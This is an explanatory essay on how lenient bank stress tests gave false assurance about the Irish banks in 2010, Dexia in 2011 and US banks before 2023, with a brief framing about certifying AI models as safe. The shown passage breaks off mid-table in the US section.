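# False assurance from lenient bank stress tests and what it warns about certifying AI systems as safe

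## What a stress test measures and what a pass means

In a supervisory stress test, a public authority estimates how banks would fare in a hypothetical bad economy. US authorities ran the first prominent one in 2009, during the financial crisis, and regular tests are now part of bank supervision in both the United States and the European Union. Supervisors publish the results for each bank, and depositors, investors and governments take a good result as a reason to trust the bank.

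That trust was sometimes a mistake. European supervisors passed Irish banks in 2010 and the Franco-Belgian lender Dexia in 2011, months before governments had to rescue them, and the US tests before 2023 did not examine the interest-rate risk that brought down several American banks. Government bodies now also test AI models, and some people want an official body to certify models as safe. Whether a mistaken pass could mislead the public about AI as it did about banks depends first on what a pass means. This is easier to see in banking, where the arithmetic behind a pass fits on half a page.

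Three authorities have run the bank stress tests discussed here. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the EU test of 2010. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in 2011 and has coordinated the EU tests since. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the central bank, tests the largest banks.

### Capital and the capital ratio

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and money borrowed from investors. The rest of its funding is capital, chiefly what shareholders paid in and the profits the bank kept. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against saying that banks "hold" capital, because capital is a source of funding rather than money set aside. Unlike deposits, capital does not have to be repaid, so when a borrower defaults, the loss reduces capital first and depositors still get their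 money. When losses exceed capital, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

How much capital a bank needs depends on how risky its assets are, so supervisors give each kind of asset a risk weight, low for safe assets and high for risky ones. Multiplying every asset by its weight and adding up the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is then

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

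A bank can raise its ratio by adding capital, by shrinking, or by moving into assets with lower weights. The ratio also depends on how capital is defined. CEBS used Tier 1 capital in 2010 because EU law had no common definition of the stricter Core Tier 1, which the EBA adopted a year later. A 6% ratio is easier to reach under Tier 1 than under Core Tier 1.

Harbour Bank, an invented example, has €100 billion of assets. It owns €20 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero, €40 billion of mortgages at 50% and €40 billion of business loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = €60 billion. It owes €94 billion to depositors and other lenders, which leaves €6 billion of capital and a capital ratio of 10%.

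### The four steps of a test

The tester begins with an adverse scenario, a set of assumed bad economic conditions. In the 2026 US test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise to 10% and that prices would fall by 30% for houses, 39% for commercial property and 58% for shares. Suppose that Harbour Bank's scenario is a two-year recession.

The next step is to estimate what the scenario would cost the bank. Suppose it permanently loses 2% of the value of its mortgages and 5% of the value of its business loans. Those losses are €0.8 billion and €2.0 billion, or €2.8 billion in total, against which the bank earns €1.0 billion over the two years. In the American arrangement, which Judge describes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the regulator writes the scenario and runs its own model on data the bank provides. In the EU, banks run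 their own models under tight constraints, and national supervisors check the work.

The third step is to recompute the ratio. Harbour Bank has 6.0 + 1.0 − 2.8 = €4.2 billion of capital left, and 4.2 ÷ 60 is 7.0%.

The denominator stays at €60 billion because the test assumes a static balance sheet. The rules for the EBA's latest exercise, *2025 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2024), require banks to assume that they replace every maturing loan with a similar one, keep the same mix of business and raise no new capital. Without this rule, Harbour Bank could assume that it would sell €10 billion of business loans at full price after taking its losses. Its risk-weighted assets would then drop to €50 billion and its ratio would rise to 8.4%, with no extra capital. The rule is sensible because few buyers pay full price in a recession, but it also means that the projected ratio describes a bank that doesn't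 adjust its business as the economy collapses. CEBS applied a looser version in 2010 and counted capital raisings and disposals that banks had publicly announced before July of that year.

Finally, the tester compares the ratio with the pass mark, the minimum a bank must still have at the end. With a pass mark of 6%, Harbour Bank passes.

CEBS used that figure in 2010, when the legal minimum was 4%. Regulators now rely less on a pass mark. The EBA set none for 2025, and national supervisors feed the results into their regular review of each bank. The Federal Reserve compares the projected ratios with the legal minimum. Since 2020 it has also used each bank's projected fall to set an extra capital requirement, although it has frozen those requirements until 2027 while it revises its models. In the 2026 test, the 32 banks had projected losses of $708 billion, and their combined ratio fell from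 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, against a minimum of 4.5%. Every bank stayed above the minimum, which most people would call a pass.

The original US test was designed to include two elements besides the arithmetic, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025): publication of each bank's results, and supervisors' judgement of how well the bank plans its capital. Barr is a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009. For some years the Federal Reserve could restrict a bank's payouts to shareholders because of a poor judgement alone, but the Board gave up that power in 2020.

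### Changing one thing at a time

Only the test differs between the rows of this table. Harbour Bank starts with the same loans, depositors and €6 billion of capital in each one.

| What changes | Losses (€bn) | Capital left (€bn) | Ratio | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.0% | 6% | Pass |
| Pass mark rises to 8% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.0% | 8% | Fail |
| Scenario: business loans lose 8% instead of 5% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0% | 6% | Fail |
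| Coverage: the test also counts a 12% fall in the price of the government bonds | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.0% | 6% | Fail |
| Coverage: the bank is too small for the test | none computed | none computed | none | 6% | No result |

The pass mark is the easiest of the three choices for an outsider to check, because the tester publishes it and anyone can redo the comparison. Scenarios are harder to judge, since one can be harsh on some risks and mild on others. The 2026 US scenario combines a collapse in share and property prices with falling interest rates, which raise bond prices. That makes it severe for a bank with shaky borrowers but much milder for a bank whose weak point is a large holding of long-term bonds.

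Coverage means which institutions and which risks a test includes, and gaps in it are the easiest to overlook. The 12% in the table is the price fall that CEBS assumed for five-year Spanish government bonds. CEBS applied such falls only to bonds in a bank's trading book, which holds assets valued at current market prices. It left out bonds that banks meant to keep until repayment, because it assumed that no EU government would default. If Harbour Bank meant to keep all its bonds, it would have passed with 7% under that rule. A test that counted the price fall would have put it at 3%, below even the legal minimum.

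The omission is defensible if a bank can hold its bonds until they pay out in full, because it then gets its money back whatever happened to their price on the way. But a bank whose depositors are leaving may have to sell early and take the loss. The omission was therefore safe only if banks could find cash when people wanted their money back, and CEBS did not directly test that ability, known as liquidity.

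The last row of the table is about institutions. The EBA's 2025 sample included banks with at least €30 billion in assets, gave national authorities some discretion to add others, and aimed to cover roughly 75% of the banking sector. According to the Federal Reserve's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), US stress-test rules apply to banks with $100 billion or more in assets. Many of the smaller banks above that line take the test only every other year, which is why the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks in 2026 and 22 the year before. A bank outside the sample cannot fail, and a reader who sees that every tested bank passed may well assume that the untested banks are sound too.

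### Three readings of a pass

When a supervisor announces a pass, people tend to confuse three claims: that the bank kept enough capital in the scenario, that the bank is sound, and that the banking system is sound. The calculation supports only the first, and only conditionally. The bank's capital ratio would stay above the pass mark if this recession came, the loss estimates were right and nothing outside the test's coverage went wrong. Supervisors have been fairly careful to say so. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) states that the results "are not forecasts of expected outcomes", and the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, said on publication that treating them as a forecast would be misleading.

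Calling a bank sound is a much stronger claim. It means the bank can withstand whatever is reasonably likely to hit it, including a rush of withdrawals. Farag and colleagues distinguish a bank that is insolvent because losses have used up its capital from one that defaults because it has run out of cash. A bank can run out of cash even if its capital looked adequate, and each problem can cause the other. Doubts about capital make depositors leave, and selling assets in a hurry to pay them produces losses that use up capital.

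A bank can also improve its result without becoming safer. Barr describes how some US banks in the late 2010s bought cheap short-term hedges, contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little protection, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them as a recession approached, when they would have become prohibitively expensive.

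CEBS distinguished a bank's test result from its health when the result was bad. MFSA's *Questions & Answers 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise* (2019), the Maltese regulator's copy of CEBS's list of questions and answers, covers whether people should keep their money in a bank that did not pass. CEBS replied that such a bank "is by no means insolvent", since the 6% mark was a benchmark for one exercise and the legal minimum was 4%. That is correct, and for the same reason a ratio of 6.1% does not show that a bank is safe.

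The claim that the whole system is sound is broader still, because it also covers untested banks and the ways one bank's failure can spread to others. CEBS was less consistent about this claim. In its 2010 report, it said the results suggested "a rather strong resilience for the EU banking system as a whole", and added that this was partly due to government support, which made up about 1.2 percentage points of the combined capital ratio. A few pages later, it warned readers not to extrapolate the analysis directly to the EU banking system as a whole. The 91 tested banks held 65% of the system's assets. CEBS also declined to say whether each national banking sector was safe and sound, and referred people to the national authorities.

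Regulators still move from the narrow claim to the wide one, often in publications from the same day. According to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025), the largest EU banks "would be resilient" to a severe hypothetical scenario. In its press release, the EBA (2025) wrote that "European banks remain resilient even under a severe hypothetical economic downturn", which keeps the condition but drops the word "largest", so a result for 64 banks reads like one for all of them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, said its June results "underscore the strength of the banking system" (Federal Reserve, 2026). She may well be right, because the combined ratio never came near the minimum, and surviving a severe recession on paper is some evidence of surviving other shocks. But results for 32 banks in one scenario cannot establish that the whole system is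 strong.

False assurance is confidence that rests on a pass and exceeds what the test could show. It can exist even if the bank never fails. Its size depends partly on how lenient the test is, meaning how likely weak banks are to pass, whether because of the pass mark, the scenario or the coverage. Suppose 20 of 100 banks are weak and every sound bank passes. If 10 of the weak banks also pass, then 10 of the 90 passing banks are weak, or about 11%. If 18 of the weak banks pass, then 18 of 98 are weak, or about 18%, which is barely below the 20% among all the banks. A depositor who stops worrying because her bank passed is overconfident in both cases, but she learns almost nothing from a pass on the more lenient test.

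### AI evaluation and certification

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* quotes the definition in the International AI Safety Report of 2025, "systematic assessments of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts", and notes that there is no single agreed way to classify such tests. An evaluation might find, for instance, that a model completed some share of a set of hacking tasks when testers gave it certain tools and a certain amount of time. Unlike an evaluation, a certification requires a standard, a recognised body that formally states the standard has been met, and people who will act on that statement without repeating the test. Harbour Bank's 7.0% is like an evaluation result. The announcement that it passed, from an official supervisor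 and against a fixed mark, is much closer to a certificate, even though CEBS never used the word. The two most important government bodies for AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

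## The European tests of 2010 and 2011: the Irish banks and Dexia

On 23 July 2010 CEBS, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission presented the CEBS results almost as a certificate. In a joint press release, published by the ECB as *Publication of the results of the EU-wide stress-testing exercise* (2010), they wrote that the results "confirm the overall resilience of the EU banking system". According to ForexLive, ECB vice-president Vítor Constâncio told reporters that the tests were "severe, rigorous and very comprehensive".

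Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of what its banks had cost the state. In the next year's test, the EBA passed Dexia on 15 July 2011, and in October three governments had to step in to keep it from defaulting.

### The July 2010 test

National supervisors in 20 countries tested 26 large cross-border banking groups and 65 mostly domestic banks, using accounts from the end of 2009 and an adverse scenario for 2010 and 2011. Seven banks ended below the pass mark, a 6% Tier 1 capital ratio. The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010) lists them as Germany's Hypo Real Estate, the Agricultural Bank of Greece and five Spanish savings banks, and reports that many critics thought the test too easy. Together the seven needed €3.5 billion. CEBS calculated that the whole sample had about €388 billion more capital than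 the pass mark required.

The critics had a weaker case on loan losses than on other points. CEBS projected losses of €245 billion in 2010 and €267 billion in 2011, both above the record €206 billion of 2009. These losses are not obviously mild, even though the scenario assumed that the euro-area economy would shrink by only 0.2% and then 0.6%, after a fall of 4.1% in 2009.

The projection of bank income looks generous. The 91 banks earned €270 billion before loan losses in 2009, and in the adverse scenario they still earned €250 billion in 2010 and €258 billion in 2011. CEBS read this as a sign that banks' income resists shocks, although banks and supervisors had made the projections themselves. A year later the EBA projected a fall in this income of about 28%. If CEBS had used the same fall, the banks would have earned roughly €120 billion less over the two years, lowering their combined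 capital ratio by about one percentage point before tax.

CEBS was also generous about government bonds, because its price falls applied only to trading books. Falls of 23.1% for Greek bonds, 14.1% for Portuguese, 12.8% for Irish and 7.4% for Italian ones, with smaller falls for most others, cost the 91 banks €28.2 billion. The same shock made borrowing dearer for firms and households, which added €38.9 billion of bad loans. (The executive summary of the CEBS report attaches the €38.9 billion to the trading book, but the detailed chapter and the totals support this reading.)

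In a technical note published with the results, the ECB acknowledged that banks kept most of their government bonds outside the trading book. For those bonds, the scenario left governments' default probabilities unchanged, even though it included a government debt crisis and raised the default probabilities of companies, households and banks.

### Which Irish banks CEBS tested

In each country CEBS added banks in order of size until the sample covered at least half of national banking assets. In Ireland the sample was two banks, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks (AIB). Bank of Ireland finished the adverse scenario with a ratio of 7.1%. Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* gives AIB's ratio as 6.3%, while other accounts give 6.5%. Neither CEBS's aggregate report nor the Irish authorities' announcement gives ratios for individual banks. On either account of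 its result, AIB cleared the pass mark by half a point or less.

In Ireland, picking banks by size left out those with the worst losses, although it is a reasonable way to draw a sample. It excluded Anglo Irish Bank, a property lender that the state had nationalised in January 2009, and the building society Irish Nationwide. It also excluded two smaller lenders, Irish Life & Permanent and EBS.

Anglo was visibly in trouble without a stress test. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July* (2010) includes new national accounts, published a week after the results. They show that the state put €8.3 billion into Anglo and €2.7 billion into Irish Nationwide in the first three months of 2010, after putting €4 billion into Anglo in the previous quarter. Those payments and new borrowing raised the government's liabilities by 17% in a single quarter. Statisticians recorded the Anglo money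 as a transfer that added to the deficit, as they usually do when a government doesn't expect to get its money back.

AIB appears to have passed partly on capital it had not yet raised, because CEBS counted capital raisings that banks had announced before July. In March 2010 the Irish authorities had carried out their own review and told AIB to raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. On 23 July the Central Bank of Ireland announced that AIB and Bank of Ireland both met the European requirement and needed no capital beyond what the March review had demanded. Bank of Ireland had already raised more than the review required of it. AIB had an approved plan to sell assets and issue shares by December, and the government had promised to buy any shares that investors did not want.

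Harbour Bank, the invented example, shows how much such a rule can matter. When its business loans lost 8%, it finished with €3 billion of capital and a ratio of 5.0%, so it failed. If it had announced beforehand that it would raise €1 billion, and the tester had counted that money, its ratio would have been 4 ÷ 60, or 6.7%, and it would have passed despite being no stronger on the day of the announcement.

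It made some sense to count AIB's plan, because a government commitment meant the money would very likely arrive. But AIB's pass then depended on the Irish state's ability to pay, and the state was also paying for Anglo. CEBS left this risk out of the test by assuming that no government would default.

The loss estimates for Irish loans also look low. The ECB calculated reference figures for how much default probabilities in each country would rise from their 2009 level by 2011. For company loans, the rise was 61.3% in the euro area and 21.7% in Ireland. For mortgages, it was 20.8% and 3.6%. The ECB derived these figures by multiplying the expected change in each economy by a measure of how strongly defaults respond to such changes. Irish output had already fallen by 7.1% in 2009, and even in the adverse scenario it fell by only another 2.1% in 2010 and then grew by 1.0% in 2011. Because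 much of the damage to the economy came before the starting point, the method projected little further damage to the loans.

The 2009 figures did not capture the losses to come, because property lenders often recognise losses years after prices fall. Banks and national supervisors could use their own estimates instead of the ECB's reference figures, so we can't tell from those figures exactly what went into AIB's result, but the common benchmark for checking it was lenient.

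### From the July result to the November rescue

Ireland had guaranteed most of its banks' debts since the autumn of 2008. In its July 2010 bulletin, the Central Bank of Ireland noted that the EU had approved an extension of the guarantee. The Central Bank expected the extension, the European stress tests and the new rescue fund to help market conditions improve further.

In September a large amount of debt that the banks had issued under the 2008 guarantee fell due, and they had trouble replacing it. Meanwhile a new state agency, NAMA, was buying the banks' property-development loans at heavy discounts, which turned doubtful loans into definite losses. On 30 September the authorities put the state's bill for Anglo at €29.3 billion, with perhaps €5 billion more in a bad case. They also told AIB, which had passed the European test ten weeks earlier, to raise €3 billion on top of the original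 €7.4 billion, a 40% increase in its capital requirement.

Investors then began to doubt the state's finances, because it was backing the banks and absorbing their losses. In CEBS's adverse scenario, the interest rate on ten-year Irish government bonds reached 6.7% at the end of 2010 and 7.8% at the end of 2011. The actual rate passed 8% in November 2010. Large depositors withdrew money, and the banks replaced it with loans from the central bank. The government asked for international help on 21 November, and a week later the EU and the International Monetary Fund agreed a package of €85 billion, of which up to €35 billion was for the banks.

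The European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2011 test allows a rough check on the July 2010 passes. The three Irish banks that took part had a combined Core Tier 1 ratio of 6.2% at the end of 2010. Without any capital raised in 2011, the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) put their combined ratio after the adverse scenario at minus 0.1%, with two of the three below 2%. With the capital that Ireland committed after retesting its banks in early 2011, the combined ratio was 9.8%.

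The comparison is not exact, because the EBA used a stricter definition of capital, harsher Irish property assumptions and accounts dated a year later. Still, it is hard to explain a fall from around 7% to below zero by different definitions and one autumn of worsening conditions. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), a short comparison of the two exercises, notes that both Irish banks that passed in 2010 later needed significant extra capital, most of it from the Irish government.

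### What the EBA changed in 2011

The Irish rescue embarrassed CEBS, and the EBA made the next test harder in several ways.

| | July 2010 | July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | CEBS | EBA |
| Banks in the results | 91 | 90 |
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 | 5% Core Tier 1 |
| EU output in the adverse scenario | 3 points below the baseline | 4 points below the baseline |
| Government bonds in the trading book | Price falls | Price falls |
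| Other government bonds | No loss from default | Provisions based on credit ratings |
| Funding | Ability to find cash not tested | Higher cost, but lenders always renew |
| Banks below the pass mark | 7 | 8 |
| Combined shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

The new pass mark was probably the smallest change in 2011. The EBA stopped counting hybrids, instruments that are partly debt and partly capital, and calculated that this cut the banks' capital by 17% on average. Reducing the 2010 mark of 6% Tier 1 by 17% gives about 5% Core Tier 1, which was the 2011 mark. The new mark was therefore about as high as the old one for an average bank, but much harder to meet for banks that had relied on hybrids. One German state-owned bank withdrew shortly before publication because the EBA refused to count some of its capital, so the results cover 90 banks instead of 91.

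The test was harder than its eight failures suggest. On the accounts for the end of 2010 alone, 20 banks would have failed, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. But the EBA had announced that it would count capital that banks raised or fully committed by the end of April 2011, and banks raised about €50 billion in the first four months of that year. By setting a test and giving banks time to prepare, the EBA got weak banks to become stronger, which is a real achievement. Of the eight that still fell short, five were Spanish, two Greek and one Austrian. Another 16 passed with capital ratios between 5% and 6%.

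For government bonds outside the trading book, the EBA told banks to estimate an expected loss, the probability that a government defaults multiplied by the share of the money that lenders would lose. For the lowest credit rating short of default, it used a probability of 36.15% and a loss of 40%:

0.3615 × 0.40 = 0.145

A bank with €100 of such bonds therefore had to set aside about €15. In principle this closed the gap in the 2010 test, but the amounts were small. Across all 90 banks, provisions for government debt came to €11.5 billion, while the banks held €98.2 billion of Greek government debt alone, about two-thirds of it in Greek banks. Greek bonds were already trading far below their face value in July 2011. In late October, euro-area leaders and bondholders' representatives agreed on a 50% cut, more than three times the EBA's expected loss.

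The EBA also added a shock to funding costs. Banks had to assume that they would pay more for deposits and borrowed money, and that they could pass on no more than half of the increase to customers, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. But the EBA kept each bank's mix of funding as it was at the end of 2010, so the test did not include lenders withdrawing their money.

### How Dexia passed

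Dexia lent mainly to local governments in France, Belgium and elsewhere, and also ran retail banks. Belgium, France and Luxembourg had already rescued it in 2008. On 15 July 2011 Dexia announced that it needed no additional capital, and the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011) confirmed that Dexia's capital ratio would fall from 12.1% to 10.4% in the adverse scenario, against a pass mark of 5%. The Belgian supervisor added that the test's assumptions were meant to restore confidence in the banks.

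Dexia's published result sheet, *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l’échelon de l’Union européenne* (2011), lists €17,002 million of Core Tier 1 capital and €140,835 million of risk-weighted assets, which confirms the starting ratio of 12.07%. The sheet gives two versions of the adverse result.

| Dexia | Core Tier 1 (€bn) | Risk-weighted assets (€bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 17.0 | 140.8 | 12.1% |
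| End of 2012, adverse scenario, unchanged business | 15.5 | 166.7 | 9.3% |
| End of 2012, adverse scenario, with restructuring plan (the published result) | 15.2 | 146.4 | 10.4% |
| As above, without the adjustment for unrealised bond losses | 5.8 | 146.4 | 4.0% |

The difference between 9.3% and 10.4% comes from an exception to the static balance sheet rule. The Commission had required Dexia to shrink in return for allowing the 2008 rescue, and the EBA let banks count such restructuring plans. Dexia's total assets therefore fell from €548 billion to €449 billion during the test, at a cost of only €0.3 billion in capital. The result assumed that Dexia could dispose of nearly €100 billion of assets during a severe downturn without losing much on them. Dexia would have passed comfortably without the exception.

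The last row is a simple subtraction and does not come from Dexia or the EBA. It concerns a €9.4 billion line in Dexia's sheet that adjusts capital for "valuation differences in other AFS assets". AFS, or available for sale, is an accounting category for bonds that a bank isn't actively trading but might sell before they mature. When such a bond falls in price, the bank records the loss in its shareholders' equity. Under a rule called a prudential filter, many European supervisors then let banks add the loss back when calculating their capital ratio.

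The argument for the filter, as for leaving such bonds out of the 2010 price falls, is that the loss is temporary if the bank can wait for repayment. For Dexia, however, the filter accounted for more than half its capital. Without it, the bank would have started the test at 5.4% and finished at about 4.0%, a fail. The subtraction is crude, since a full calculation would also have to account for tax and for contracts that Dexia held to offset some of the losses. But it shows how heavily the pass depended on Dexia being able to hold its bonds to maturity.

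Those bonds included large amounts of debt from the governments that investors trusted least. Dexia reported €15.8 billion of Italian government debt, €3.5 billion of Greek, €1.9 billion of Portuguese and €1.5 billion of Spanish. About €12.8 billion of the Italian debt was in the longest maturity band in the EBA's template, labelled 15 years. Of the €57.5 billion that Dexia had lent to governments of all kinds, only about €0.5 billion was in its trading book. The price falls in the EBA's scenario applied only to the trading book and cost Dexia €4 million over the two years. New provisions against the rest of its government debt came to about €760 million.

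Dexia would have passed the EBA's test even if the EBA had assumed a total loss on the bank's Greek government debt. Its capital ratio in the adverse scenario would still have been about 8%.

### How Dexia ran out of cash

Dexia was vulnerable because it lent for much longer than it borrowed. Its loans to towns and its government bonds ran for decades, but it funded many of them with money it had to borrow again every few weeks or months. This works as long as lenders keep renewing their loans. In the summer of 2011, three things went wrong at once.

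One was the short-term borrowing itself. As the debt crisis spread from Greece towards Italy and Spain, money-market funds and other banks lent less to European banks or lent for only days at a time. Dexia had to find other funding, mainly loans for which it handed over bonds as collateral.

A lender who accepts a bond as collateral lends less than its market price and asks for more bonds if the price drops. As its Italian and Greek bonds lost value, Dexia had to pledge more bonds for each euro it borrowed and had fewer left to pledge.

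The third drain on Dexia's cash came from its protection against rising interest rates. Dexia received fixed interest on its long-term loans and paid variable interest on its short-term borrowing, so a rise in rates would have hurt it. To avoid that risk, it had signed swaps, contracts under which it paid other banks a fixed rate and received a variable one. When general interest rates fall, a swap loses value for the side paying the fixed rate, which then has to hand over cash as collateral. Rates for the safest borrowers fell sharply that summer as investors fled to German bonds, and Dexia had to hand over cash at once. The fall in rates also made its fixed-rate loans worth more in theory, but a loan to a town does not produce extra cash when its value rises.

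On 3 October the credit-rating agency Moody's announced that it might downgrade Dexia because of concerns about its funding. A downgrade would have made lenders even more nervous. The share price collapsed and depositors began withdrawing money. On 4 October the French and Belgian governments promised support, and on the weekend of 8 and 9 October they agreed to break the bank up. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing.

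A bank can run out of cash while its capital ratio still meets the pass mark. Suppose that Harbour Bank has €6 billion of capital, no recession is in sight, and its short-term lenders decide not to renew €20 billion of loans. The bank cannot sell its mortgages and business loans in a week, so it sells its €20 billion of government bonds. Their price has dropped by 12%, so it receives €17.6 billion and defaults on the remaining €2.4 billion. The loss on the bonds reduces its capital to €3.6 billion. Its risk-weighted assets are still €60 billion, because the bonds had a risk weight of zero, so its capital ratio is 6%, the pass mark in the 2010 test.

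Raising the pass mark would not solve this. With a mark of 8%, Harbour Bank would fail after the sale but would have passed the day before, when its ratio was 10%. To find the problem in advance, a tester has to ask how much money the bank must repay in the next month and how much cash it could raise by then at falling prices. The EBA did not include that question in the test it published, though Dexia's sheet gives some indication of the answer. In the adverse scenario, Dexia's funding cost rose from about 2.1% to 4.7%, and its net interest income fell by a quarter. Dexia described the assumptions about funding costs and government debt as very cautious.

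### The officials' defence

On 5 October a Commission spokesperson defended the test, saying that the economic background had changed since July because government bond markets had worsened (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011). The day before, Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible for financial regulation, had made the same point and added that the problem was now more one of liquidity than of solvency.

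The claim about conditions is true but incomplete. Investors trusted Italy less in October than in mid-July, and the bank run happened in the autumn. But most of what made Dexia vulnerable was already on its balance sheet at the end of 2010, more than six months before the results. The long-dated Italian bonds, the €9.4 billion of unrealised losses and the dependence on a restructuring plan are all in the sheet that Dexia published on 15 July. In May, Dexia had announced that it would sell assets faster than planned, at an expected cost of €3.6 billion.

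The European Banking Authority (EBA) also knew of the danger. On the day of the results, it wrote to national supervisors that EU banks were "under severe strain" and warned that a worse government debt crisis could reduce both the price of banks' bonds and the availability of funding. It added that the indirect effects of such a crisis, including funding problems at a wider set of banks, might matter more than direct losses on bonds. It was particularly concerned about short-term borrowing from abroad. This is a fair description of what happened to Dexia twelve weeks later. When officials blame events that they described as possible at the time of the test, they are admitting that the test left those events out.

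Barnier's remark about liquidity is a better defence, since Dexia did run out of cash before it ran out of capital. But anyone who had relied on the pass needed to know whether the bank would repay, and this defence accepts that the pass did not show that. The distinction between a shortage of cash and a shortage of capital also soon blurred. Dexia reported a loss of €11.6 billion for 2011, while its projected losses for the whole two-year adverse scenario were €1.6 billion. Part of the loss came from breaking up the group and part from Greek bonds, so it is not a pure measure of what the EBA missed. But once the bank could no longer keep its assets, losses that the filter had treated as temporary started to become permanent.

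In the same week, according to Agence Europe, EBA chair Andrea Enria told the European Parliament that the accounting category Dexia used for government debt would have to be dealt with. Under that category, Dexia did not have to hold more capital when the bonds lost value. By December the EBA had told large banks to hold extra capital against those price falls.

CEBS, the ECB and the Commission defended the 2010 test in advance, in the press release of 23 July. They argued that the adverse scenario was severe and unlikely, and that "accordingly" the results confirmed the system's resilience. This reasoning works only for risks that the scenario contains. The argument was also weakened when the interest rate on Irish government bonds passed the scenario's worst figure within four months. CEBS's best defence was its own caveats about liquidity and government defaults.

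### Leniency, omission and later events

Leniency explains most of the mistake in passing AIB. Its loans to property developers were bad in July 2010, and its supervisor had already asked it to raise €7.4 billion. AIB would very probably have failed a test of the same kind that used harsher loss estimates and did not count capital it had yet to raise. The case of Bank of Ireland is less clear, because it had already raised capital and had a wider margin. The collapse of confidence in the Irish state hurt it more than any problem of its own. The withdrawals from both banks that autumn were a liquidity problem, which CEBS had left out of the test. Later events decided when the withdrawals happened but did not create the bad loans.

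CEBS did not test Anglo Irish Bank or Irish Nationwide, so it did not wrongly pass them, but it was a mistake to call the banking system resilient without testing them. A higher pass mark or a harsher scenario would not have helped, because those affect only the banks in the sample. CEBS could have included both banks by waiving its size rule for Ireland, and the government's payments to Anglo were reason enough to do so.

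Dexia's result was falsely reassuring mainly because the test left out a risk. Lenient treatment of bonds also contributed, and Dexia would probably have failed under a stricter definition of capital. But even a fail would have greatly understated the problem. At a capital ratio of 4.0%, Dexia would have been about €1.5 billion short of the pass mark, and a supervisor would have asked it to raise that sum over several months. Three months after the test, it needed governments to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing.

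The EBA also asked supervisors to make banks strengthen their capital if they had finished only just above the 5% pass mark and held a lot of debt from governments in difficulty. Dexia held a lot of this debt, but the request didn't cover it because its ratio was 10.4%.

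## The US tests before the 2023 bank failures

Three large American banks failed in the spring of 2023: Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 10 March, Signature Bank two days later and First Republic on 1 May. None of them had ever taken the Federal Reserve's stress tests, though people often say that they had passed, as Dexia had passed the EBA's. False comfort came instead from general statements about the strength of large banks, and from a test scenario in which interest rates fell or stayed near zero.

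### Why the Federal Reserve had not tested them

After the 2008 crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to run annual tests of bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with assets of $50 billion or more. A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat companies between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve put most of those companies into a group called Category IV and decided to test them only every other year.

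| Bank | Assets at the end of 2022 | Why it had never taken the Federal Reserve's test |
|---|---|---|
| SVB | $212 billion | Its first test was due in 2024 |
| First Republic | $213 billion | It had no holding company |
| Signature | $110 billion | It had no holding company |

SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in 2021, but it did not have to comply with the test rules until January 2023. Because Category IV tests took place only in even-numbered years, its first would have been in 2024. Federal Reserve staff calculated that under the old rules SVB would have been tested every year from 2020. SVB had also run its own annual test since 2014, until the 2018 law ended that requirement. The Congressional Research Service's (2023) statement that SVB "had never undergone a stress test" is therefore true only of the Federal Reserve's tests.

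Signature and First Republic were stand-alone banks whose main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve tests holding companies, so it would not have tested these two under the old rules either.

These gaps were easy to miss. When the Federal Reserve (2022) announced that it would test 34 banks that year, it wrote that its tests "help ensure that large banks are able to lend" even in a severe recession. Most readers would consider a bank with $200 billion in assets large. Such statements probably didn't lead many depositors to choose SVB, but politicians and journalists had little reason to ask which large banks the Federal Reserve had left out.

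### Interest rates in the 2022 scenario

SVB would probably have passed a stress test in 2022 if the Federal Reserve had tested it. The severely adverse scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) assumed that unemployment would rise to 10%, share prices would fall by 55% and commercial property prices would fall by nearly 40%. It also assumed that the slump would cut inflation from 8.25% to about 1.25% within three quarters, so there would be no reason to raise interest rates.

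In reality there was no slump, and inflation stayed high. The Federal Reserve itself raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% by February 2023. The table compares the Fed's assumptions about Treasuries (US government bonds) with what happened.

| | Start of the 2022 test | Severely adverse scenario | Baseline scenario | Actual, last quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
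| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.1% | Near zero throughout | Rises to about 1.5% by early 2025 | 4.0% |
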